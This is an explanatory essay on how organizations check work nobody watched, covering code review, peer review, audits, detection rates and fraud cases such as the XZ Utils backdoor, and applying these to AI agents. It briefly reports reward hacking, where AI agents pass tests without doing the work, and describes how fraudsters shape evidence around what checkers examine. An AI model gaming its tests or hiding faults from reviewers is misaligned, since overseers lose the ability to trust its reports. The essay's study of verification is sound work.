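# How organizations verify weeks of human work, and what carries over to AI agents

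## Accepting work that nobody watched

Organizations pay for a lot of work that nobody watched. A firm spends hours or days reviewing accounts, a bridge design or software that took weeks to make before signing off on it. This usually goes well, and the reasons matter more now that companies also give long tasks to AI systems.

Suppose a wholesaler suspects that it has overcharged some of its customers. It hires a contractor to go through ten years of invoices, write a program that recalculates each one, and list the refunds due. The contractor delivers the program and the list six weeks later. Under the contract, the wholesaler then has two days to accept the work and pay, or to refuse and say why. Six weeks is thirty working days, so the wholesaler has about one hour to check every fifteen hours of work, which is too little time to redo the job.

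Economists call the wholesaler the principal, the party that hands over work, and the contractor the agent, the party that does the work and knows more about how it went. The contractor may have skipped the hardest invoices and filled in guesses, and the wholesaler, who wasn't watching, can't see that. This problem is called hidden action. The contractor may also know something the wholesaler doesn't, for example that the recalculation goes wrong on invoices in foreign currency. This second problem is called hidden information, and closer supervision helps less with it, because someone could watch every keystroke and still not know enough about currency conversion to notice the error.

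Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly, for someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, under that person's control and with a duty of loyalty to them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of disloyalty that is also useful outside the law. A principal wants 100 widgets and expects to pay $10,000. The agent finds a seller who asks only $9,000, charges the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference, so the principal still receives all 100 widgets at the expected price.

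Verification means gathering evidence, during or after the work, that it meets what the principal asked for. The widget example shows why the kind of evidence matters. You can check the result by counting the widgets, and the count will be right. Only a check on how the agent got them, such as looking at the seller's receipt, reveals the missing $1,000. The wholesaler can likewise run the program on fifty invoices whose correct totals it already knows, or it can read the code and ask how the contractor handled the odd cases. Checking the result usually takes less work, provided somebody knows what a correct result looks like. If nobody does, the principal has to check how the work was done, and most of the evidence about that comes from the worker.

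### Five ways of checking

In code review, another programmer, usually a colleague on the same project, reads a proposed change before it is added to the code. Programmers call the proposal a pull request. The reviewer sees the changed lines, the author's description and the results of automatic tests, but not the approaches that the author tried without success. Many projects block a change until a reviewer approves it, so the reviewer can reject it or ask for another version.

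Scientific peer review happens after the research is finished. A journal's editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who are typically unpaid. They read the argument, the methods and the figures. Some journals also give them the data and code, but hardly any expect them to repeat the experiment. The reviewers make recommendations, but the editor decides whether to publish. A rejected author can submit the paper to another journal.

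In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's accounts for the year by comparing a sample of transactions with invoices, contracts and confirmations from banks. It does some of this work during the year and most of it after the year ends. Auditors can ask for documents, which peer reviewers rarely do. They can't rewrite the accounts, but they can refuse to give a clean opinion, which lenders and shareholders treat as a warning.

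Inspectors check construction while the work is still going on. An inspector, in many places a public official, visits at fixed stages, such as after the crew lays the steel bars and before it pours concrete over them. At such a stage, called a hold point, the crew must stop until the inspector approves. The inspector can order the crew to tear out bad work and can withhold the final certificate, which is required before anyone may move in.

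The wholesaler is in the same position as a client accepting a contractor's work. The client, or a specialist the client pays, tests the finished product against criteria in the contract. If the product fails, the client can refuse to sign, demand repairs and hold back payment. Many contracts also provide for retention, which lets the client keep part of the price for some months in case a defect shows up late.

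Of these five, only the construction inspector routinely sees the work before it is covered up. The others mostly see a finished product and a record that the worker helped prepare.

### Inspection, incentives and selection

None of these checkers redoes the work, so something besides checking must account for part of its reliability. Reliability has three possible sources. Inspection finds defects already in the work. Incentives discourage defects because the worker may lose the fee, owe damages or get a bad reputation. Selection happens before the work begins, when the principal picks someone unlikely to produce defects, based on training, past jobs or the word of a person the principal trusts.

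From the outside it is hard to tell which of them is doing the job. Let *p* be the chance that a delivery contains a serious fault, and let *d* be the chance that the client's check finds it. If the client sends back everything it catches, the chance that a faulty delivery arrives and gets through is

*p* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose one firm's contractors deliver work with a serious fault 20% of the time, and the firm's checks catch half of these faults. A second firm has better contractors, who deliver work with a serious fault 10% of the time, but it never checks anything. At both firms, one delivery in ten has a serious fault that goes unnoticed. The two firms would report the same experience with outside contractors, and both might conclude that their procedures work.

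If both firms take on a new worker who produces a serious fault 60% of the time, 30% of deliveries will go wrong unnoticed in the first firm and 60% in the second. Inspection affects *d*, while incentives and selection affect *p*, so you can infer little about a different kind of worker from a good record with human workers unless you know whether *d* or *p* produced that record. This is the main difficulty in applying any of the five practices to AI.

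The division is not exact, because the prospect of inspection is itself an incentive. A contractor who expects the client to examine the code will probably write it more carefully, so that expectation may have prevented many faults even when the inspector finds none.

All of this costs money, and the standard terms for these costs come from *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. They considered a manager who runs a company that other people partly own, and who therefore enjoys all of a lavish office while paying for only part of it. They divided agency costs into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on measuring and restraining the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, for example by buying a guarantee or submitting to an audit. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because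 the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served the principal best.

In an example with invented numbers, two days of an engineer's time to check the work cost $1,600, and the contractor spends $500 on insurance that pays out if the refunds are wrong. Despite both measures, mistakes cost the wholesaler $3,000 on average. The agency cost is the total, $5,100. A third day of checking would cost another $800, so it would be worth buying only if it cut the expected loss by more than that. A sensible principal therefore stops checking while some faults remain, and a fault that gets through does not by itself show that anyone was careless.

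Bonding requires an agent with something to lose. As Riedl and Desai point out, human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties for misconduct, but software agents cannot.

### What AI agents can now finish

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. It acts, observes how its surroundings have changed, and acts again, whereas a chatbot that suggests an itinerary leaves the traveler to act on it. Given the wholesaler's job, an agent would open the invoices, write the program, run it, read the error messages and revise the code, perhaps hundreds of times, before anyone looked at the work.

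Such work is usually measured by its task horizon, the time a skilled person would need to do it. The evaluation nonprofit METR popularized this measure, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

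This number measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is like a freelancer on the first day, not an employee who already knows the project.

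By May 2026 METR's tasks were too short for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks for METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, a six-week job like the wholesaler's would come within reach in a little over nine months.

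The figure of a week is uncertain because METR mostly estimated the human times for the new tasks. The trend looks more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, about as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a forty-hour week, that is a range of 17 to 92 hours.

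A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks were self-contained, came with clear instructions and could be scored by a computer, while ordinary work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on November 18, estimates how often the company's coding agents succeed at jobs its own researchers give them, and the figures are far lower than a one-week horizon would suggest. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate,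 so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability.

AI agents do finish longer jobs, but they often need people to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post in the series dated September 6, announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain, so even the success rate depends on how well the work can be checked.

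AI models seem to handle much shorter tasks in the workplace than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark and workplace horizons at a success rate of 80%, which is closer to what an employer would want than 50%. On real tasks, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those estimates were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured directly, so the exact multiples may be off. But a test at the research group Epoch AI also found that models fell short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

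METR's update also included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models are improving, though. A year earlier every one scored "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. METR's own researchers had to score the designs because no automatic test could.

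Automatic scores on the other tasks also need checking, because an AI agent can pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to check, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for signs of this, both with AI models and by hand, and several people review anything found before any score becomes final. An evaluation of about a thousand runs needs a day of computing in theory, but typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of these checks and partly because the test equipment breaks down.

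## Detection rate: how many defects reviewers find

METR searches its test runs for cheating, but it can only count the cases it finds. Everyone who relies on a check has this problem. They would like to know the check's detection rate, which is the share of the defects present that the check finds. If a program contains ten bugs and a reviewer finds six, the reviewer's detection rate is 60%. The detection rate is the *d* in the formula for faulty work that gets through.

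People often confuse the detection rate with the share of review comments that point to possible defects. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper by Microsoft researchers Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' blog post about the paper, *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, explains that this is a percentage of comments, many of which aren't about bugs, so it doesn't show what share of bugs reviewers catch.

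Suppose the reviewer of the ten-bug program writes 40 comments, six about bugs and 34 about names, layout and style. Only 15% of the comments concern bugs, but the detection rate is 60%. If a colleague writes two comments, both about bugs, then 100% of the colleague's comments concern bugs, but the detection rate is 20%.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's commercial AI review tool, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 code changes that each contained a known bug. AI judges rated 78% of the tool's comments as useful, but the tool pointed out the known bug in only 8.1% of the changes.

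A detection rate doesn't mean much without the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. A reviewer who objects to every line will catch every bug, but the review will be useless.

### Counting defects that nobody found

To calculate a detection rate, you need to know how many defects there were, including the ones everyone missed. Researchers have three ways to find out.

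Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting defects themselves. They then know the exact total and can give the same flawed document to any number of reviewers. But planted errors may not resemble the ones people make. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of hardware designs and concluded that artificial bugs had hidden the models' misses. He recommends using real defects where possible.

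They can also wait for the missed defects to surface. Porter, Siy and colleagues considered this the most accurate method in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), but it gives no answer until well after a project ends. It also overstates the detection rate, because some defects never surface. If a reviewer finds six bugs and customers later report four more, the rate appears to be 60%, but it is actually 40% if another five bugs remain in the code.

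The third method, capture-recapture, estimates the total from how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For code, suppose reviewer A finds 20 defects and reviewer B, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. B has found 10 of A's 20 defects, or half. If B is equally good at finding the defects that A missed, then B's 15 are about half of everything, and the program had about 30 defects. In general, if A finds *n*₁ defects, B finds *n*₂ and they share *m*, the estimated total is

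*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together, the two reviewers found 25 different defects (20 + 15 − 10), so about five of the estimated 30 remain. Reviewer A's detection rate is 20/30, or 67%, and reviewer B's is 15/30, or 50%.

When the reviewers find no defects in common, the formula divides by zero. A variant by the statistician Chapman avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end. For A and B, it gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5.

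This method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. The second assumption is usually false. Suppose a program has 20 obvious bugs, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, two reviewers find 18 bugs each and have 13 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 25. Since the reviewers have found 23 different bugs, they will think about two remain, when 17 do. If the reviewers divide the work between them, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is much too high.

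Statisticians have developed models that relax these assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types, by whether the bugs are equally easy to find and whether the testers are equally good. But better estimates need more people. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors, more than most teams would assign to one piece of work. It is also hard to check how accurate the estimates are. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that Eick and colleagues, who brought the method to software, applied it to 13 review sessions for which nobody knew the true number of defects.

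### Code review by people

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection at IBM in the 1970s. Reviewers read the code alone, then meet to collect the defects they found, and the author fixes them afterwards. The organization sets time aside for this and often gives reviewers a checklist. Code review today is much lighter. Colleagues fit it in when they have time, without a meeting or a required checklist. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014) that most of the older evidence for reviewing code comes from formal inspection, so it may not apply to the lighter kind.

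Porter and colleagues tested how many reviewers a formal inspection needs, working with a team at Lucent Technologies that was writing software for telephone switching systems. Over 18 months the team held 88 inspections, and the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Inspections with one reviewer found fewer defects than those with two, but four reviewers found no more than two did. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two separate teams didn't help.

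This is surprising because the reviewers seldom found the same defects. In the typical inspection, no defect appeared on two reviewers' lists, so each extra reviewer should have added something. The meetings may be part of the explanation, because larger groups threw out more of the issues their members had brought, and Porter and colleagues suspected that some of these were real defects. In the typical inspection, 30% of the defects found were ones that nobody had noticed before the meeting, but groups of four found no more of these than groups of two.

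Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture but dropped it because of the lack of overlap between reviewers. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, and inspections found about 12 defects per thousand lines. That is only three or four defects per inspection, so two reviewers could easily have found none in common by chance. The researchers compared defects per thousand lines instead of detection rates. Their experiment shows that four reviewers found about as much as two, but it doesn't show whether either group found most of the defects. Only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while reading turned out to be true defects, which is close to Microsoft's 15%, but neither figure measures how many defects the reviewers missed.

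McIntosh and colleagues studied lighter review by counting the bugs that developers fixed in each component during the six months after release. They covered four releases of three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and compared components of similar size, complexity and history. Components where reviewers had skipped many changes had up to two additional defects, and components where reviewers had approved changes with little discussion had up to five additional defects. The share of changes reviewed mattered significantly in only two of the four releases. This makes sense, because a reviewer who approves a change without reading it properly still counts as having reviewed it.

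It's hard to know how much of this the reviews caused. A careful team may both write better code and discuss it more. Its components would then have fewer defects even if the reviewers caught nothing. In the earlier formula, the difference could lie in *p*, the chance that the work is faulty to begin with.

Reviewers also seem to do worse on large changes, though much of the evidence is weak. Entropic Thoughts gives a rule of thumb that in the first hour of reviewing each day, a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes, as long as they read less than about 50 lines in that time. The post takes this from the 2010 book *Making Software*, whose chapter on code review is by Jason Cohen. He founded a company that sells code review software, so these numbers are best treated as vendor data. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite large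 studies in which a smaller proportion of the comments on bigger changes were useful, but this again measures comments rather than the share of defects found. Their own experiments did measure detection, and found that AI reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in a larger change.

The evidence above does not include a solid detection rate for human code review. Entropic Thoughts repeats a claim from a 2003 book that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time, but gives no method for counting the defects that reviewers missed.

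### Peer review of papers

The evidence is better for scientific papers, because researchers have run trials with deliberately inserted errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyzes a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers disguised three published papers about randomized trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%.

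The trial mainly tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another studied a training package at home, and a control group got no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, report that on the second paper the home-study group found 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the groups' initial performance. Just over 80% of each training group had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organization that assembles medical evidence, looked at ten studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

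An earlier experiment produced almost the same detection rate. Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript full of deliberate errors and published the results in an emergency medicine journal in 1998. Reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, according to the abstract, as quoted in slides from the VEITHsymposium medical conference. Among those who recommended revising the paper, the detection rate was 29.6%. Of all the reviewers, 68% didn't notice that the manuscript's results did not support its conclusions.

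The 29% detection rate may not be typical. The BMJ reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so they may have tried less hard than usual, or harder because someone was scoring them. Some recognized that the papers were corrupted versions of published articles and looked harder for errors. Others may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, which would make the detection rate too low. But reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not. Over 60% of them noticed that the randomization was biased, compared with less than 40% of the others.

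Whether a 29% detection rate is good enough depends on what the review is for. In the control group, 76% of reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found less than a quarter of its major errors. If a paper has nine serious flaws and a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of finding each, the reviewer will find at least one 95% of the time. That is good enough for a journal that only wants to keep out terrible papers. But if a paper has a single serious flaw, the reviewer will usually miss it, and an author who wants a complete list of repairs will get less than a third of it. The wholesaler with the refund program probably has a single serious flaw to find, since a competent contractor is unlikely to make nine serious mistakes.

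A checklist seems to help more than a day of training. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 beginners who had never reviewed a randomized trial. Each took an online course and then checked one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that lists the information a trial report should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups. The user ticks whether each item is there. The tool also prompts the user to compare the trial's main outcome with the registered one, since authors sometimes switch outcomes. Experienced reviewers had worked out the correct answers separately.

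The beginners caught 86% of the incompletely reported items. The journals' ordinary reviewers had caught 20% in their existing reports on the same manuscripts. For switched outcomes, the detection rates were 61% and 11%. But the beginners also raised more false alarms. They flagged 39% of the items that were complete, compared with 23% for the ordinary reviewers, and they reported a switch in 23% of the cases where there was none, compared with 2%. On a manuscript with four incomplete and four complete items, a beginner would catch three or four of the incomplete ones and wrongly flag one or two of the complete ones. That tradeoff is probably reasonable for a check that should take no more than half an hour.

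The ordinary reviewers raised concerns about 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, so an editor could not tell from their comments whether an item was incomplete. But nobody had asked them to go through these items, and some may have noticed a gap without thinking it worth mentioning. The comparison is therefore partly between people with a list and people without one. A list also only works for defects that someone can describe in advance, so it will catch a missing paragraph about randomization much more reliably than a conclusion that doesn't follow.

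### What more reviewers add

If one reviewer finds 29% of the errors, the obvious remedy is to add more reviewers. Suppose each of them has the same chance *d* of finding any given error, and that one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with another's. An error then gets past one reviewer with probability 1 − *d* and past all *n* reviewers with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Together they find

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

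of the errors. At 29% each, two reviewers find about half, three find 64% and ten find 97%. So even in this favorable case, a journal that uses three reviewers misses more than a third of the major errors.

Real reviewers do worse, mainly because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any given easy error and an 8% chance of finding any given hard one. Each reviewer still finds 29% of the errors on average, but two reviewers together find only 45% and ten find only 78%. The ten reviewers find nearly all the easy errors but miss almost half of the hard ones.

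The BMJ trial suggests that errors do differ in this way. Biased randomization was the error reviewers noticed most often in all three papers, and they were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. Capture-recapture goes wrong for the same reason, and both calculations make a team think it has found more of the errors than it has. Reviewers with the same training or information also tend to miss the same errors, which makes the overestimate larger.

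### AI reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough that an organization could use ten on everything, so it matters how many defects one reviewer finds and how many new ones each additional reviewer finds.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence from the reviewer. On the average paper, 60% of the criticisms by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three criteria, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human. But all three models made more incorrect criticisms, with 82% to 86% of their criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human.

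The models are about a year old, so current ones may well do better. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. This may have raised the models' average, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out the weak ones.

These figures measure the quality of comments, not the detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in the 82 papers. The nearest substitute is the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also raised. By this measure, one AI reviewer did about as well as a second human reviewer, raising 27% of the criticisms compared with 26%.

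Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Three of them together raised 46% of a human reviewer's criticisms, while the layering formula, which assumes independence, gives 61%. Kim and colleagues also compared criticisms in pairs, taking one from each of two reviewers of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point 21% of the time when both reviewers were AI models, compared with 3% when both were human. The models came from three different companies, so buying from several suppliers doesn't fully remove the overlap.

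AI reviewers find problems that people miss. About a quarter of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. Several scientists praised them for opening the authors' code and comparing it with the text, and one admitted that they don't do this regularly themselves because it takes so long. The most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. One model criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing data that physicists at the CERN laboratory ordinarily keep private. In a number of cases, the models also reported information as missing when it was in the paper.

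Researchers can come much closer to measuring a detection rate for code, because projects record the bugs that people later find and fix. Yang and colleagues traced 1,000 bugs in open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them, and had AI agents review those changes without telling them there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. The rate for Opus 4.6 was 47.7% five months earlier.

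The 1,000 bugs include some that human reviewers caught before the change was merged and some that people discovered only afterwards. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs caught early and 64.2% of those discovered later. Whatever review the project did at the time had missed the later group, so an agent that finds most of them can catch bugs that the existing review misses. These results don't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person, because Yang and colleagues didn't test people on the same bugs, and the collection can't include bugs that nobody has noticed.

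The agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from one large company's private code. Understanding the bugs in those changes more often required knowing the rest of the project. The models also can't have trained on private code, so these results may better predict how an agent will do inside a company.

Other tests give lower numbers. In Pereira and colleagues' study, the best systems found about a third of the known bugs overall and nearly half of the most severe ones. The study used older models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and its simplest setup showed the model only the changed lines and asked for a review in a single pass. Having the model criticize and revise its own review improved the results for every model. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether review tools raise the same issues as human reviewers did, reported a rate of about 40% in March. Results range from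 8% to 80% depending on the tool and the bugs, so a published detection rate is not much use to a particular firm. The firm would do better to run the tool on its own past changes that it knows were faulty.

It would also need to run the tool on changes it knows were fine. Mahmud gave twelve models pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one with a bug. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that all but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If ten designs in a hundred were faulty, a model with the 59% rate would reject almost all of the ten, along with about 53 of the 90 correct ones. Engineers would soon stop reading its objections. The designs had no more than 134 lines, so the low miss rates may not hold for larger ones.

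AI models find a smaller share of bugs in review than they fix when given a description of the problem. By late 2025, the top coding agents could fix more than 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. Pereira and colleagues built a review test from bugs in the same collection. Models of a similar generation, given the change that had introduced the bug and no hint that anything was wrong, found about a third. *The End of Code Review* (2026) uses the 70% figure as its most direct evidence that coding agents can displace human reviewers, but that figure measures how often agents fix problems already described to them, and a reviewer has no such description.

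The evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed and 68% of those that only humans had reviewed. That could mean the AI reviews were worse, or that people didn't bother to review pull requests they had no interest in merging. In either case, merge rates don't measure how many defects reviewers find. The paper also quotes Qodo, which sells a review agent and reported that 81% of the users it surveyed saw improvements in quality, but that figure isn't a detection rate either.

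Most of these researchers recommend using AI reviewers alongside people. The overlap figures support this, since AI and human reviewers repeated each other's findings far less than AI reviewers repeated one another's. But Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers were given AI-written reviews and saved no time. The AI's comments drew the developers' attention, and they found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. If a person reads the AI's comments first, the two reviews are no longer independent, so it is probably better for the person to look at the work before seeing what the AI found.

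## Error and fraud: why reviews miss deliberate deception

The detection rates so far are all for defects that nobody was trying to hide. A programmer who mixes up two variables doesn't know the mistake is there and so does nothing to hide it, which gives a reviewer a fair chance of looking in the right place. Fraud is a defect or false report that its author made on purpose and tries to hide. The author can put it where the reviewer is unlikely to look, and often adds false evidence that everything is fine.

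Suppose the wholesaler tests the refund program on fifty invoices whose correct totals it already knows, and the program has an honest bug that gets 5% of all invoices wrong. If the fifty are typical, the chance that at least one comes out wrong is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Now suppose a dishonest contractor has found out which fifty invoices the wholesaler uses for its test. The contractor stores the correct totals for those fifty in the program and has it make up the rest. The program could be wrong on all the other invoices and still pass. The same test that had a 92% chance of catching the bug has no chance of catching this fraud.

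So a detection rate measured on honest errors is a poor guide to how often reviewers catch fraud. The errors planted in the BMJ trial count as honest ones here, because the researchers didn't forge records to get them past the reviewers. Extra reviewers also help less against fraud, since ten people who read the same forged bank letter will probably all believe it.

False evidence is common in fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for. The perpetrator created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%. Only 11% involved no concealment.

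### Four frauds that passed their checks

Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, published dozens of papers about experiments that never took place. He would design a study with a colleague or student, say he had arranged for a school to take part, and come back with a file of invented data. His co-authors accepted the files. Peer reviewers saw averages and significance tests that looked like those of any successful experiment. Three young researchers in his department noticed irregularities and reported him in 2011, and Stapel confessed. The committees that investigated him found fraud in 55 publications (*Flawed Science*, 2012).

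In audit, the best-known recent case is Wirecard, a German payments company that reported €1.9 billion in cash that didn't exist. The accounting firm EY, which Wirecard paid to audit it, approved the accounts for about a decade. Much of the money was supposedly in Asian bank accounts that a trustee managed. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, without asking the bank in Singapore directly. The newspaper had been publishing doubts about Wirecard for years, partly based on documents from a lawyer in the company's Singapore office. Wirecard hired another firm, KPMG, to clear its name, but KPMG couldn't verify that the money existed. By then the cash was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines, and in June 2020 both said that the documents bearing their names were false.

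XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending it useful changes and became one of its maintainers, the people who approve changes and publish new versions. In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor, which would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on other people's computers. Anyone could read the project's code, but most of the backdoor was inside files that looked like damaged archives for testing the program. The instruction that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public code that a reviewer would normally read. Linux distributors accepted the package because it came from a maintainer. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins took about 0.8 seconds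 instead of 0.3, and traced the delay to XZ.

The Testwell case is different because the fraudsters were the inspectors. Contractors in New York hire licensed laboratories to test their concrete, partly because the city's buildings department has few resources. Testwell was a leading laboratory that worked on the Freedom Tower and the new Yankee Stadium. For one type of report, it was supposed to test the strength of a proposed concrete mixture. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Kancharla* (2014), Testwell instead calculated the results with a formula and certified that they came from real tests. Builders accepted a report that carried an engineer's signature and stamp. Investigators found scores of blank reports that Testwell's president had signed and stamped in advance.

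Testwell also changed the results of tests that it did perform, several thousand times on more than 100 projects. The prosecutors' theory, as described in *People v Barone* (New York Appellate Division, First Department, 2012), was that staff removed odd results so that the projects' engineers wouldn't ask questions. If so, Testwell shaped its evidence around what the checkers looked for. Clients could see whether inspectors arrived on time, and the same document quotes a developer's representative who testified that Testwell's always did and that its president "did a great job".

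The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public agency in charge of the Freedom Tower site, ran its own tests of the concrete's strength. Its results averaged about 10,000 pounds per square inch, although Testwell had certified at least 12,000, according to the trade magazine ENR's *Indictment Filed Against New York's Biggest Concrete Testing Laboratory*. The Port Authority and the Yankees passed information to the district attorney. There had been other signs. Testwell charged $300 or $500 for reports that cost about $4,000 when it did the laboratory work, and some arrived within days although the building code required longer waits between tests. Reports written months apart had improbably similar numbers. A client could have noticed these signs by comparing several reports or asking about the price, but probably not by reading one report carefully.

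A jury convicted Testwell's president and a vice-president, whose final sentences were 16 months to four years each, according to FindLaw's *People v. Barone*. Prosecutors later charged a laboratory that had taken over some of Testwell's projects with faking reports as well, according to DNAinfo's *Concrete Testers Indicted for Allegedly Faking 3000 Safety Reports* (2011). In *Safety Inspectors Charged With Fabricating Hundreds Of Gas Pipeline Test Results*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes similar charges against two gas pipeline inspectors.

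All four checks relied on evidence that the worker had supplied or handled: Stapel's data files, the trustee's screenshots, Jia Tan's package and Testwell's stamped reports. A more careful reading of it might have caught some of the fraud, since Stapel's data contained irregularities. But the other three frauds came out when somebody got evidence from another source, by asking the banks, timing a login or testing the concrete again. These cases are famous and came to light in dramatic ways, so they can't show how fraud usually comes out.

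### How organizations find fraud

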